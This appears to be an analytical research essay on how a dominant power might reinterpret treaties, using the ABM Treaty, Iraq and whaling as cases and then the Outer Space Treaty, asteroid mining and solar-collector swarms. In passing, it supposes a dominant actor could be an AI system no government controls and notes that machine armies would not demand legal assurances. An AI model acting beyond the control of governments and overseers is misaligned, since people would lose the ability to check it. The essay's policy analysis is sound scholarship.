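Vagts (2001), in *Hegemonic International Law*, observes that a single dominant power may find law convenient, if only because weaker states need to know what it expects of them. Krisch (2004), in *Imperial International Law*, adds that general rules save a strong state from bargaining with every other state over every case. Krisch also credits law with two benefits that Ikenberry found in institutions: easier enforcement and some protection after the state's power declines. In return, the strong state must honour rules it dislikes and make new ones in a setting where weak states are formally its equals.

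These benefits shrink as a state's lead grows, for law as well as for institutions. Krisch notes that a state able to set the rules alone does not need to negotiate them. Reinterpretation should therefore tempt a leader most when its lead is large but incomplete, so that an open breach could still unite its rivals. A fully dominant actor would offer a legal argument only if it still cared what its own citizens or foreigners thought.

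### From an undefined word to an accepted practice

Suppose the treaty between the United States and China gives each side half of the asteroids, but nobody thought to define "asteroid". The winner's lawyers write an opinion that a rock which a company has broken up and rebuilt as a station is a spacecraft that belongs to the company. A company then dismantles one small asteroid in the other side's half. The winner invites friendly governments to license their own companies on the same terms, and several accept. The loser protests, but the quantities are tiny. Twenty years later, companies have dismantled thousands of asteroids, and the winner cites the conduct of a dozen states as proof that the treaty allows it.

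Vague wording in a treaty favours the state that can act on its own reading of it. Vagts recalls that Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who worked to justify Nazi domination of Europe, admired the drafting of a 1903 treaty between the United States and Cuba. Cuba agreed that the United States could intervene to maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". The treaty did not define an adequate government, so in practice the United States decided what counted as one, and it occupied the island from 1906 to 1909.

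Buzas's *Evading international law* describes a related practice, evasion, in which a state intentionally keeps to the letter of a treaty but violates its purpose. Japan did this with the whaling convention of 1946, which lets members kill whales for research. After a ban on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, Japan licensed "research" hunts that killed hundreds of whales a year, and the meat was sold. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt was not for scientific purposes. The next year Japan began a redesigned programme and withdrew such disputes from the court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the convention, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and gave up the Antarctic hunt. The ruling did affect Japan, but Japan had accepted the court's jurisdiction beforehand, which a state that expected to become dominant might not do.

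### What the rules of interpretation allow

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the rules for interpreting treaties. The United States never ratified the convention, but according to the United Nations' *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, the two articles also apply as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

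Under Article 31, a reader must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The argument about dismantled asteroids would probably fail this test, because it would defeat the treaty's purpose of dividing the asteroids equally.

Under Article 31, as reproduced by the law firm Aceris Law, interpreters must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice "which establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, calls both "authentic means of interpretation", since the parties made the treaty and can settle its meaning together.

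Later practice can give a treaty a meaning far from its wording. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's five permanent members for any important decision, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour. But the Council has long let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that practice as valid.

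Under Article 32, a reader may use supplementary evidence, such as records of the negotiations, to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to find one if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or produces an absurd result.

A state that wants to reinterpret a treaty through practice needs the agreement of the parties. Its own practice is not enough, however powerful it is, and neither is the practice of a dozen allies if another party objects. But silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. A weaker state should therefore protest every time an asteroid is dismantled, however small the asteroid, which takes almost no effort. The dominant state then cannot lawfully claim that the treaty's meaning has changed, although it can still keep the asteroids.

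### The broad reading of the missile treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union exposed to each other's missiles. Its Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that included lasers in space. Two years after the programme began, Reagan's national security adviser told him in McFarlane (1985), *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that a new interpretation of the treaty "came to light" while officials were exploring how far it limited that research.

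The dispute was about whether the treaty covered lasers. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the traditional or narrow reading, those three were only examples of 1972 technology, so a laser that shot down missiles was also an ABM system and Article V banned testing it in space. A separate annex, Agreed Statement D, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, said that if systems "based on other physical principles" were created, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them.

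Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the list in Article II was complete, so Article V did not apply to lasers. On his reading, only Agreed Statement D covered them, and it restricted deployment but not development or testing. He added that the statement would have been redundant if the articles already covered future technology, and that Soviet negotiators had resisted American proposals to limit such technology.

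These were real arguments, and even Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and was by then advising Reagan, thought the legal question ambiguous. But Sofaer had completed the study in two and a half weeks without consulting any of the other American negotiators. McFarlane announced the result on a Sunday television programme on 6 October 1985. The Soviet government called it "a deliberate deceit".

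The next day, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, Nitze warned McFarlane that the same method could help the Soviet Union, which the United States was accusing of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. That accusation relied on reading another agreed statement in the light of the whole treaty. The Soviet defence relied on reading that statement alone, much as the new American argument read Agreed Statement D.

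Reagan's directive of 11 October 1985, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, then called the broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept the programme within the narrow one. It acknowledged that this made research slower and more expensive. Supporters of the broader interpretation thought the narrow one too restrictive. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the most essential projects could not go ahead under it.

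The negotiating records weakened Sofaer's case. In 1971 President Nixon had instructed the American team to seek a ban on all mobile defences, whatever technology they used. That September the American negotiator Sidney Graybeal asked the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov whether the proposed text covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. In December another American, Raymond Garthoff, proposed adding the word "currently" to Article II because there could be future systems. The Soviet team accepted it over the objections of some of its members.

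Later practice weakened his case further. Before October 1985 no official American statement had directly supported the broad reading, and the Pentagon had kept its tests within the narrow one. In June 1985, months before McFarlane's announcement, the chief of the Soviet general staff had explained in *Pravda* that the treaty banned tests of laser defences in space. This is close to an ideal case for applying Article 31, because the treaty had only two parties and both had said and done the same thing for 13 years. In March 1987 eight of the American negotiators wrote in support of the narrow reading.

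When the Senate considered the treaty in 1972, the defence secretary told it in writing that the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, opposed it because of that ban. Sofaer first claimed that this record supported the broad reading, then withdrew the claim and blamed "young lawyers" on his staff. He argued instead that a president had wide freedom to disregard what officials had told the Senate about a treaty before it voted. The dispute about lasers then became one about the Senate's constitutional powers, which drew in senators who might not have cared about lasers.

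Officials had begun to call the broad reading the "Legally Correct Interpretation", or LCI. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged Reagan to restructure the programme around it immediately. In February 1987 Shultz advised against haste in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*. Most of Congress still believed the narrow reading, and might cut off the programme's funding if the government began to act on the broad one. Shultz proposed letting the Senate examine the negotiating record, completing a study of how the parties had behaved since 1972, and consulting the allies. The study was still unfinished sixteen months after the government had announced the broad reading.

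By then some officials wanted to go further. Rockets that hit missiles in space were much closer to being ready than lasers, but they were plainly interceptors, and even the broad reading did not allow testing interceptors in space. State Department records describe a proposal for a reading "broader than the broad interpretation", under which one exotic component would exempt a whole system. Nitze rejected it because it would make the treaty trivially easy to evade.

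Congress settled the practical question late in 1987 by barring spending on tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and it renewed the ban every year. When the Senate approved another arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988, it required the government to get Senate consent or a new law before adopting a new interpretation of that treaty. The Soviet Union also applied pressure by refusing, until September 1989, to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons while the dispute continued. President Bush kept the broad reading as official policy but never acted on it. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in July 1993 (Malamud 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*).

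The treaty lasted less than ten years after this attempt ended. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left. Russia called this a mistake but did little about it. A treaty with a much weaker Russia no longer gave Washington much, so it had little reason to reinterpret the treaty instead of leaving. The United States was far stronger than Russia in both 1993 and 2001, and the biggest change between those years was who governed in Washington.

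### Old resolutions and a new war

A state near the height of its power used the same method in the Iraq case. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Security Council Resolution 678 authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area. In April 1991, Resolution 687 set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Neither resolution specified what would happen to the authority to use force if Iraq later broke those terms.

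American and British lawyers argued that the ceasefire had only suspended the authority to use force under Resolution 678, so a serious breach by Iraq would revive it. Their governments had acted on this argument before. When American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993, the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said that they had a mandate under the resolution. But when the Americans and British bombed Iraq again in December 1998, Russia and China objected. The lawyers could therefore cite past practice, but not practice that all states still accepted.

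In November 2002 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach", gave it a final opportunity to comply, and provided for the Council to meet and "consider" any further breach. The wording left unclear whether the United States could go to war once the Council had discussed a breach, or needed another vote first. The American ambassador told the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers", but also that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. France, Russia and China declared that it ruled out any automatic use of force. The vagueness had helped to make the vote unanimous.

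Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, at first thought that war would require a further decision by the Council. After talks with American officials in Washington, he advised on 7 March 2003 that there was a "reasonable case" for going to war without one. He added that a second resolution would be the safest course and that a court might well disagree with him. The Americans went further and held that each state could judge for itself whether Iraq was in breach, but Goldsmith knew of no other state that shared this view.

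On 17 March, after the attempt to pass a second resolution failed, he gave Parliament a short statement of the argument that left out these doubts. The Foreign Office's senior lawyers thought that an invasion would be unlawful, and one of them, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned. The invasion began on 20 March. The United States eventually listed nearly fifty countries as supporters, though only a few sent troops to fight.

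A Council resolution is not a treaty, so Articles 31 and 32 apply to it only by analogy. Judged by those articles, the legal argument for the 2003 invasion was weak. Resolution 678 dealt with the occupation of Kuwait, which ended in 1991, and the ceasefire resolution left any further steps to the Council. Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, called the war illegal in 2004, and most international lawyers outside the governments that fought it agreed. In May 2003, however, the Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, without approving the invasion. States that had rejected the legal argument still had to deal with the new rulers of Iraq.

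### Does having to argue restrain the strong?

*International Law in Times of Hegemony* (Krisch 2005) argues that international law is more than a tool of the strong, because powerful states value it as a source of legitimacy, and it can provide legitimacy only if it is partly independent of them. If the law always permitted what the strongest state wanted, that state would gain nothing by citing it. A state that wants legitimacy must therefore offer arguments that others could accept, and sometimes there are none. The ABM case supports this view. The Reagan administration concluded that it was free to test lasers in space, but for years it did not do so because it could not convince enough other people.

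But the United States gave up fairly little by holding back. Space lasers were far from ready, and Reagan, in his own directive, expected the programme to reach its goals under the narrow reading if Congress paid for it. Brent Scowcroft, later the first President Bush's national security adviser, thought in 1988 that the narrow reading would not seriously hamper research for another decade. By contrast, the gain from taking the other half of the asteroids would be immediate and enormous.

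The people who defeated the broad reading could also penalize the government for adopting it. The Soviet Union could withhold a treaty that Reagan wanted, and could use any loophole that the Americans opened. A dominant actor's rival could do neither, since it would have nothing to withhold, and a right to dismantle asteroids is worthless to a country that cannot reach them. Retired negotiators could still testify to what both sides had meant, but their testimony was effective in 1987 because senators who controlled the budget listened. Congress might keep that control if the winner were still a constitutional democracy, but its members would have to vote against their own voters' interests, which the senators of 1987 mostly did not have to do.

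A government whose reading of a treaty is defeated can still try another. Early in 1987 Nitze met John Rhinelander, who had been the American delegation's lawyer in 1972 and rejected the broad reading. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records one point of agreement, that the central issue was now what counted as a "component" rather than the choice between the broad and narrow readings. Even under the narrow reading, a government could test a great deal in space by describing it as something less than a component.

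In the Iraq case, the most effective demand for a legal argument came from inside the British armed forces. Admiral Michael Boyce, the chief of the defence staff, wanted a plain assurance that the war was lawful before he sent his troops into it, because he worried that they might later face prosecution. He received one within days, so his demand did not stop the war, but it did force the government to commit to a legal position that others could attack. A government with an army of machines would not face such a demand unless someone had designed the machines to make it.

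## What would the Outer Space Treaty forbid a dominant actor to do?

A treaty is easiest to reinterpret where its words are vague. The Outer Space Treaty, which now has 118 parties, is short, and governments signed it two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the treaty's drafters did not anticipate present uses of space, including the growth of private spaceflight, and that the treaty depends on its parties' goodwill. They still think it is the best option so far.

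The Outer Space Treaty clearly forbids a dominant state to annex Mars, put nuclear weapons in orbit or build a fortress on the Moon. But the state might want only metal and sunlight, and a lawyer could argue that the treaty allows it to take a great deal of both.

### How two lawyers would read the articles

Under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, all states are free to use outer space "on a basis of equality" and to enter every area of a celestial body, but they must do so for the benefit of all countries. The dominant state's lawyer would argue that mining is a use and therefore needs nobody's permission. The benefit clause does not specify a share that any state must hand over, and in 1967 the US Senate's foreign relations committee recorded its understanding that the United States would decide for itself how to share the benefits of its space activities. An opponent's lawyer would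 answer that every state has the same freedom, so a state that uses up a place or shuts others out of it takes away the others' freedom.

Article II, the non-appropriation principle, rules out national appropriation by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The dominant state could point out that the article mentions places but not the materials in them, and that it bars only "national" appropriation, which might leave companies free to claim land. The argument about companies is weak, because Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. A company's title to an asteroid would also mean little unless a government recognised and defended it, and doing so would amount to national appropriation.

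Under Article VI, other states know which government to complain to about a company's activities in space, but nobody has to act on the complaint. In December 2021 China told the United Nations that SpaceX satellites had twice come close to its space station, and reminded the United States that it was responsible for the company. The United States replied that there had been no significant danger of a collision.

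The treaty binds only states. If the dominant actor were a company or an AI system that no government could control, its home state would be in breach for failing to supervise it, but that would do little to help anyone. A company could also move to one of the roughly 75 countries outside the treaty. *The Artemis Accords* (Deplano 2021) cites a 2017 UN report in which delegates were already objecting to "flag of convenience" arrangements for exploiting space resources.

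Article VIII lets a state keep jurisdiction over any object it has launched and registered. It also protects ownership of such objects, including those "landed or constructed on a celestial body". The dominant state could rely on this for its landers and factories. It would have more trouble with robots made from asteroid metal, because nobody launched them from Earth and the article preserves existing ownership but does not create it. This gap could also help the dominant state, because Article VII makes states liable for damage by objects they launch and might not cover objects they build in space.

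Under Article XII, a state must open its stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to other parties' representatives, given reasonable notice and "on a basis of reciprocity". A station floating free in space does not have to admit anyone. The dominant state's lawyer could insist that a country with no stations has nothing to offer in return, and so no right to visit. An opponent would take reciprocity to mean that the visiting state must be willing to open any stations it later has. Even with a right to visit, a country that could not reach the asteroid belt would need transport from the state it wanted to inspect.

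Article IX requires each state to act with "due regard" to the interests of the others, and to consult before going ahead if it has reason to believe that its plans could cause harmful interference with another party's activities. The dominant state's lawyer would stress that consulting doesn't require getting consent, and that the state with the plans is the first to judge whether they could cause such interference. The opponent could reply that due regard has real content. Deplano found only two international tribunals that had applied the phrase, both in disputes about the sea. One of them, in a case about the Chagos Islands, declined to find "any universal rule of conduct" in it, but still ruled against Britain for creating a marine reserve around the islands without properly consulting Mauritius. A vague duty can therefore restrain a state if a tribunal has the power to hear the case,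 but the Outer Space Treaty gives no tribunal that power.

### Owning the metal but not the ground

The dominant state would have a better legal case on materials. The usual argument is that a state can own mined metal just as a fishing crew owns its catch, even though no state owns the high seas. The United States has long read Article II this way. In 1979 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that the non-appropriation principle applied to natural resources only while they were "in place".

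In 2015 Congress wrote this reading into American law with the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which entitles US citizens to own, use and sell any asteroid or space resource they obtain lawfully, including in line with US international obligations. The act also disclaims US sovereignty over any celestial body. In April 2020 an executive order declared that the United States does not view outer space as a "global commons" and directed the State Department to seek foreign support for mining it. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws between 2017 and 2021. The French text of Luxembourg's law begins by declaring that space resources are "susceptibles d'appropriation" (capable of appropriation), although Article II forbids appropriation.

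A national law cannot change a treaty for the other parties, but it counts as practice in applying the treaty. American governments have taken much the same view of space resources for over four decades, so their reading of the Outer Space Treaty is harder to dismiss than the Reagan administration's broad reading of the ABM Treaty, which came after 13 years of contrary practice.

The comparison with fish is imperfect because fish stocks can recover from a moderate catch, but an asteroid's metal is not replaced. A company that mined an entire asteroid would own every part of it without having claimed it, which looks very much like appropriation "by means of use".

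The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to settle the matter. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and called for an international system to govern mining once mining was about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined. An opponent of the dominant state could cite the agreement as evidence of what using space for everyone's benefit requires. The dominant state's lawyer could reply that nobody would have needed a new treaty to restrict mining if the Outer Space Treaty already did, and that most states refused to sign the new one.

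### Seventy-eight signatures

The American reading has spread mainly through NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. Its signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Eight states signed in October 2020. The number of signatories reached 70 in July 2026 (SpacePolicyOnline, *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, 2026), and Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026).

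Deplano concluded in 2021 that the clause on resources had not become an authentic interpretation of Article II, which would have settled the article's meaning for every party to the treaty. The signatories had agreed on a practical way of working together and had not set out to change the treaty. The clause was also circular, because it requires extraction to comply with the Outer Space Treaty without specifying which kinds of extraction comply. Eight signatures were also little evidence of agreement among all the treaty's parties.

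Only the last of these reasons has changed much. An authentic interpretation needs the agreement of all parties to the treaty, and at least 40 of them, including Russia and China, have not signed. The 78 signatures do make it easier to cite the clause as supplementary evidence of what Article II means.

The Accords drew objections from the start. Deplano quotes Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, who found them "too US-centric", and the space lawyer Stephan Hobe, who thought the Americans were trying to "legitimise their deviation from the Outer Space Treaty". Hanlon (2026) points out in *Space race 2.0* that China and Russia are promoting their own lunar station and norms and contesting what the treaty means, but have not rejected the law. Hanlon warns that an interpretation can begin to resemble customary law if states repeat it often enough and others tolerate it.

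Signatories to the Artemis Accords affirm that extracting space resources is not "inherently" appropriation, which leaves open that some extraction might be. Australia and India have both signed, but either could still object without contradicting itself if one country took most of the asteroid belt.

The Accords are also narrow in scope. According to SpacePolicyOnline, they apply only to governments' civil activities, and so not to companies or national security. *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law* notes that they cover the Moon, Mars, comets, asteroids and certain orbits and routes, but no other orbits in the solar system. A private mining fleet, a military one or a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would therefore fall largely outside the signatories' promises to share information and coordinate. The dominant state could cite the Accords' clause on resources as a precedent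 even where those promises did not apply.

The Accords put Article IX into practice through "safety zones", areas around an operation where other signatories should give notice and coordinate before they start work. A zone should be reasonable in size, change with the operation and end when the operation does. The signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies, so a zone gives no right to keep others out. But the operator sets the boundary, and the zone around a permanent mine would be permanent. Russia is poorly placed to object to safety zones because, as Deplano notes, its own space law allows it to set rules around a Russian spacecraft that foreigners must obey.

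Small zones could matter a lot where the best sites are scarce. In 2016 Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski considered the lunar peaks that are in sunlight almost all the time, which together cover only about one square kilometre. They imagined a solar telescope on one of these peaks that would work only if nobody disturbed it. Its owner could keep everyone else away without claiming territory, by demanding due regard for a scientific instrument. NASA has recommended keeping visitors two kilometres from some of its historic landing sites. A zone of that radius around a telescope would cover about 12.6 square kilometres, more than 12 times the area of all the peaks, although the peaks are too scattered for one zone to cover them all.

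### Could a state lawfully surround the Sun?

Jordan Stone argues that building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun is currently legal because every step has a precedent. Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx brought material back from asteroids, and both governments treated the material as their own with little protest. Investors have put tens of millions of dollars into companies that plan to mine asteroids. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already orbits the Sun and collects its energy. Stone acknowledges that many people think the treaty forbids mining.

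The precedent for mining rests on very small samples. Hayabusa2 returned about 5 grams of asteroid material and OSIRIS-REx about 120. The six Apollo landings brought back 382 kilograms of the Moon, and the asteroid belt has roughly six billion billion times that mass. These missions were also scientific, and Article I protects scientific investigation separately. NASA tried to create a commercial precedent in 2020 by agreeing to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, one of them for one dollar. By mid-2025, three attempts to collect the soil had failed because the landers crashed or fell over.

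There is even less precedent for building large structures from asteroid metal, which nobody has done. Astronauts assembled the International Space Station from parts launched from Earth, and Article VIII plainly covers those parts.

Collecting sunlight has the best precedent, because satellites have done it since 1958 and no government has objected. But the Parker probe's panels cover less than two square metres and deprive nobody of light, whereas a large swarm of collectors could reduce the Earth's sunlight. If the collectors were spread evenly around the Sun, inside the Earth's orbit, and caught 0.1% of its light, the sunlight reaching the Earth would fall by about as much as it does over the Sun's natural 11-year cycle. If they caught 1%, the Earth would absorb about 2.4 watts per square metre less, a cooling effect nearly as large as the warming effect of all human activity since 1750.

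The most specific parts of Article IX might not cover a swarm that blocks the Earth's sunlight. The duty to consult concerns interference with other states' activities in space, and the clause on the Earth's environment concerns extraterrestrial matter brought to Earth. An opponent would have to rely on the general duty of due regard, or on the rule in ordinary international law against causing serious harm to other countries. The dominant state could avoid the problem by leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach the Earth.

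Stone's argument also assumes that if each step is lawful, the whole must be lawful too. Courts do not always reason that way. In the 2014 whaling case, the International Court of Justice accepted that killing some whales for research was lawful, but ruled against Japan partly because the planned catch was too large for the research meant to justify it.

The treaty sets no numerical threshold at which use becomes appropriation. The closest existing case is geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. In 1976 several equatorial countries, including Colombia and Ecuador, claimed the parts of the orbit above them, and other states rejected the claims as contrary to Article II. Yet operators occupy positions in that orbit for decades, replacing each old satellite with a new one, and few governments call this appropriation. The dominant state could cite this practice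 as proof that long, exclusive use is lawful. An opponent would answer that operators hold those positions under a system that nearly all countries have joined and that reserves some capacity for late arrivals.

That answer suggests a workable test drawn from Article I, under which use becomes appropriation when it leaves other states without a comparable opportunity. A mine on one asteroid among millions would pass, but a swarm that caught most of the Sun's light would fail. Both lawyers could argue in good faith about the wide range of cases in between, and a growing swarm might cross that range before diplomats could meet.

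Article IX could even protect the swarm from competitors. Collectors nearer the Sun shade those farther out, so the state that arrived first could complain of harmful interference if a latecomer built closer in. Barentine and Venkatesan expect something similar on the Moon, where the first arrivals would take the best sites and later ones would have to settle for places where they would not disturb existing operations.

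### The same argument at the bottom of the sea

The United States is already acting on a similar reading of the law of the sea. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which about 170 parties have joined, forbids any state or company to appropriate the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and lets them mine it only through an International Seabed Authority. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining that seabed under a 1980 American law. Like the 2015 space act, that law grants rights to take minerals while disclaiming sovereignty over the place they come from. China said the order violated international law, and the head of the Seabed Authority also objected.

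The United States defends mining the deep seabed as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and argues that it is not bound by the Law of the Sea Convention because it never joined. In space it could still argue that mining is a freedom, but it could not argue that it is not bound, because it is a party to the Outer Space Treaty. That treaty would be much easier to work around, though, because unlike the Law of the Sea Convention it does not name minerals or set up a body to license mining.

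The 1980 law was in force for 45 years before a president pushed hard to use it. Seabed mining was not profitable during that time, so American restraint is weak evidence of respect for other countries' views. A seabed miner needs ships, ports and customers, many of them in countries that belong to the convention, and those countries can make its business difficult. A dominant actor with its own factories in space would not need ships, ports or customers.

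### What governments could settle beforehand

A working group of the UN's committee on outer space is trying to agree on principles for using space resources. *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), by the group's chair and vice-chair, shows the original text in black, changes made in meetings in green, and proposals not yet discussed in detail in blue. Steven Freeland, the chair, earlier wrote with Ram Jakhu that mining might not be lawful without an international framework.

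The October 2025 draft included a possible clause repeating the central claim of the Artemis Accords, that extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes the clause with several phrases in square brackets, including one that would make it subject to other principles. It also lists the clause among the points on which states had not reached a common understanding. According to the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026), a record of the 2026 session, the working group then planned to produce a consolidated draft by early September, hold up to six more meetings from 24 September, and reach consensus by 2027.

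The principles would be recommendations, and because the committee works by consensus, the United States, China or Russia could block them. But if all three accepted the disputed clause, the dominant state could cite it as strong evidence that mining is lawful. The bracketed conditions attached to the clause may then matter more than the clause itself.

Will MacAskill has proposed that governments instead use the present uncertainty to agree that the Outer Space Treaty makes de facto seizure of space resources, which he calls "seizers keepers", clearly illegal. They could do this by agreeing on what the treaty means, without amending it or banning mining. For example, they could agree that no state, together with its companies, may control more than a fixed share of the accessible asteroids or of the Sun's light without other states' consent.

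With a numerical limit, the dominant state's lawyer could no longer make most of the arguments above. Rivals would also know when to act, which is the main benefit that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from a clear rule. But governments would have to agree on the number while none of them expected to exceed it, and the United States already has reason to think it might. MacAskill's alternative is to assume that shared access will break down once space resources become valuable enough, and to work out in advance a better way to allocate them.

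### What would still be an open breach

As the law stands, a dominant state could license its companies to mine any asteroid that nobody else was using. It could also build collectors around the Sun, draw safety zones around its operations and consult other states about each new project. Opponents could dispute every stage, and would have a strong case by the time little was left for them, but there would be no obvious point at which to declare the treaty broken. The state would openly break it by claiming territory, turning away other countries' spacecraft by force or refusing all visits to its lunar stations, but it might never need to do any of these. If the treaty became inconvenient, the state could withdraw under Article XVI.

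A dominant actor might prefer to stay in the treaty, because it restricts weaker states too. The ban on appropriation prevents a country that cannot yet reach the asteroids from reserving some for later, but leaves any country that can reach them free to use them now.

For the same reason, the treaty is a poor foundation for the equal division that the United States and China might want. If each took title to half of the asteroids, both would be appropriating them, and the other 116 parties could object. The two governments could instead promise to leave each other's half alone, but neither could lawfully keep a third country out of its half. Unless they drafted the deal very carefully, whichever became dominant could argue that the division had violated the treaty from the start, and use that argument to justify taking the other's half.

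## Would a leader take space resources to keep them from future rivals?

A dominant actor might break an agreement to share space even if it had no use for the extra asteroids or sunlight. Waltz and Mearsheimer attribute much of what states do to fear of one another, and an actor with no rival today may still fear that one will appear in thirty years. Preventive appropriation means taking resources mainly to keep them from a possible future rival. If this motive is strong, a leader that wants few resources for its own use may be almost as likely to break the agreement as one that wants many.

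### What a small share would be worth

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The Earth receives roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of this, and people produce about 2 × 10¹³ watts from all sources. A swarm of collectors that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would receive 3.8 × 10²³ watts, about 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth and 19 billion times human energy production.

Some published figures are wrong. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, Jordan Stone writes that a thousandth of a full swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, which fits neither comparison. Davidson's essay for Forethought suggests that harnessing all the Sun's energy could raise output by a factor of a billion, but the Sun produces closer to 20 trillion times as much energy as people do now.

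A country left with a thousandth of the Sun's light would be far richer than any country in history, but it would have only about a thousandth as much energy as a leader that took the rest. A leader worried about its security would care mostly about that ratio. It could therefore see a promise that leaves the other side very rich as either safe or dangerous, depending on how much it keeps for itself.

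Material matters as well as light. Mercury has about 140 times the mass of the whole asteroid belt, so a treaty that divided only the asteroids would leave out a far larger source of material. A leader could hand over half of the belt as promised and still outgrow its partner by taking Mercury apart.

### Factories that build factories

Nobody could launch enough material from Earth to catch much of the Sun's light, so the usual proposal is to send a small amount of machinery that builds more from what it finds. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked through one such plan as a source of energy for launching probes to other galaxies. They wanted to know how hard it would be for a civilisation to send such probes because they were asking why people see no sign of aliens.

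Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet and throw material into space, where other machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that half of the planet is suitable, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit.

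The first square kilometre of collectors would receive about 9 billion watts, of which 300 million would be available for lifting material. Lifting a kilogram takes nine million joules, so this is enough power to lift a little over a million tonnes a year. Half of that mass would make about 135 square kilometres of collectors, so each five-year cycle would multiply the swarm several hundred times. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

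A full swarm would cover 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, about 55 doublings from the first square kilometre. Completing it in 31 years would require an average doubling time of just under seven months. At that pace, the swarm would catch only about a millionth of the Sun's light after 20 years, and would reach a thousandth less than six years before completion. Other governments could watch it for two decades without seeing anything that looked like control of the solar system.

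The finished swarm would also put other galaxies within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that six hours of its power would launch fusion-powered probes towards some 760 million galaxies. Less than two and a half hours would be enough to send lighter probes carrying antimatter to more than 4 billion.

Armstrong and Sandberg use these calculations to show what known physics seems to allow, and do not try to predict when anyone could do it. They assume that people will learn to copy anything found in nature and to automate any task. Stone notes that they omit what it would take to refine materials and build infrastructure, and thinks a swarm built from asteroids is more likely. The collectors in such a swarm would have to be very light, because the whole asteroid belt, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would weigh about 57 grams per square metre, less than printer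 paper.

Stone expects the work to take 20 to 60 years. When a commenter asked where that range came from, Stone cited an unpublished model and called the range a subjective opinion. Another commenter compared today's space technology to a medieval blacksmith's workshop, and the machinery needed for a swarm to a modern battery factory. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves cite a probe designed in 1980 that would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly.

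### What a year's head start buys

Suppose two powers build the same kind of industry in space, but one starts a year earlier. If both industries double at the same rate, the earlier one stays larger by a constant factor, 2 raised to the number of doublings in that first year. Once the two powers have used up the available material, the one that started first owns more of it by the same factor.

| Doubling time | Leader's industry compared with the follower's | Leader's share when the material runs out |
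|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 1.001 times | 50.03% |
| 10 years | 1.07 times | 52% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 77% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
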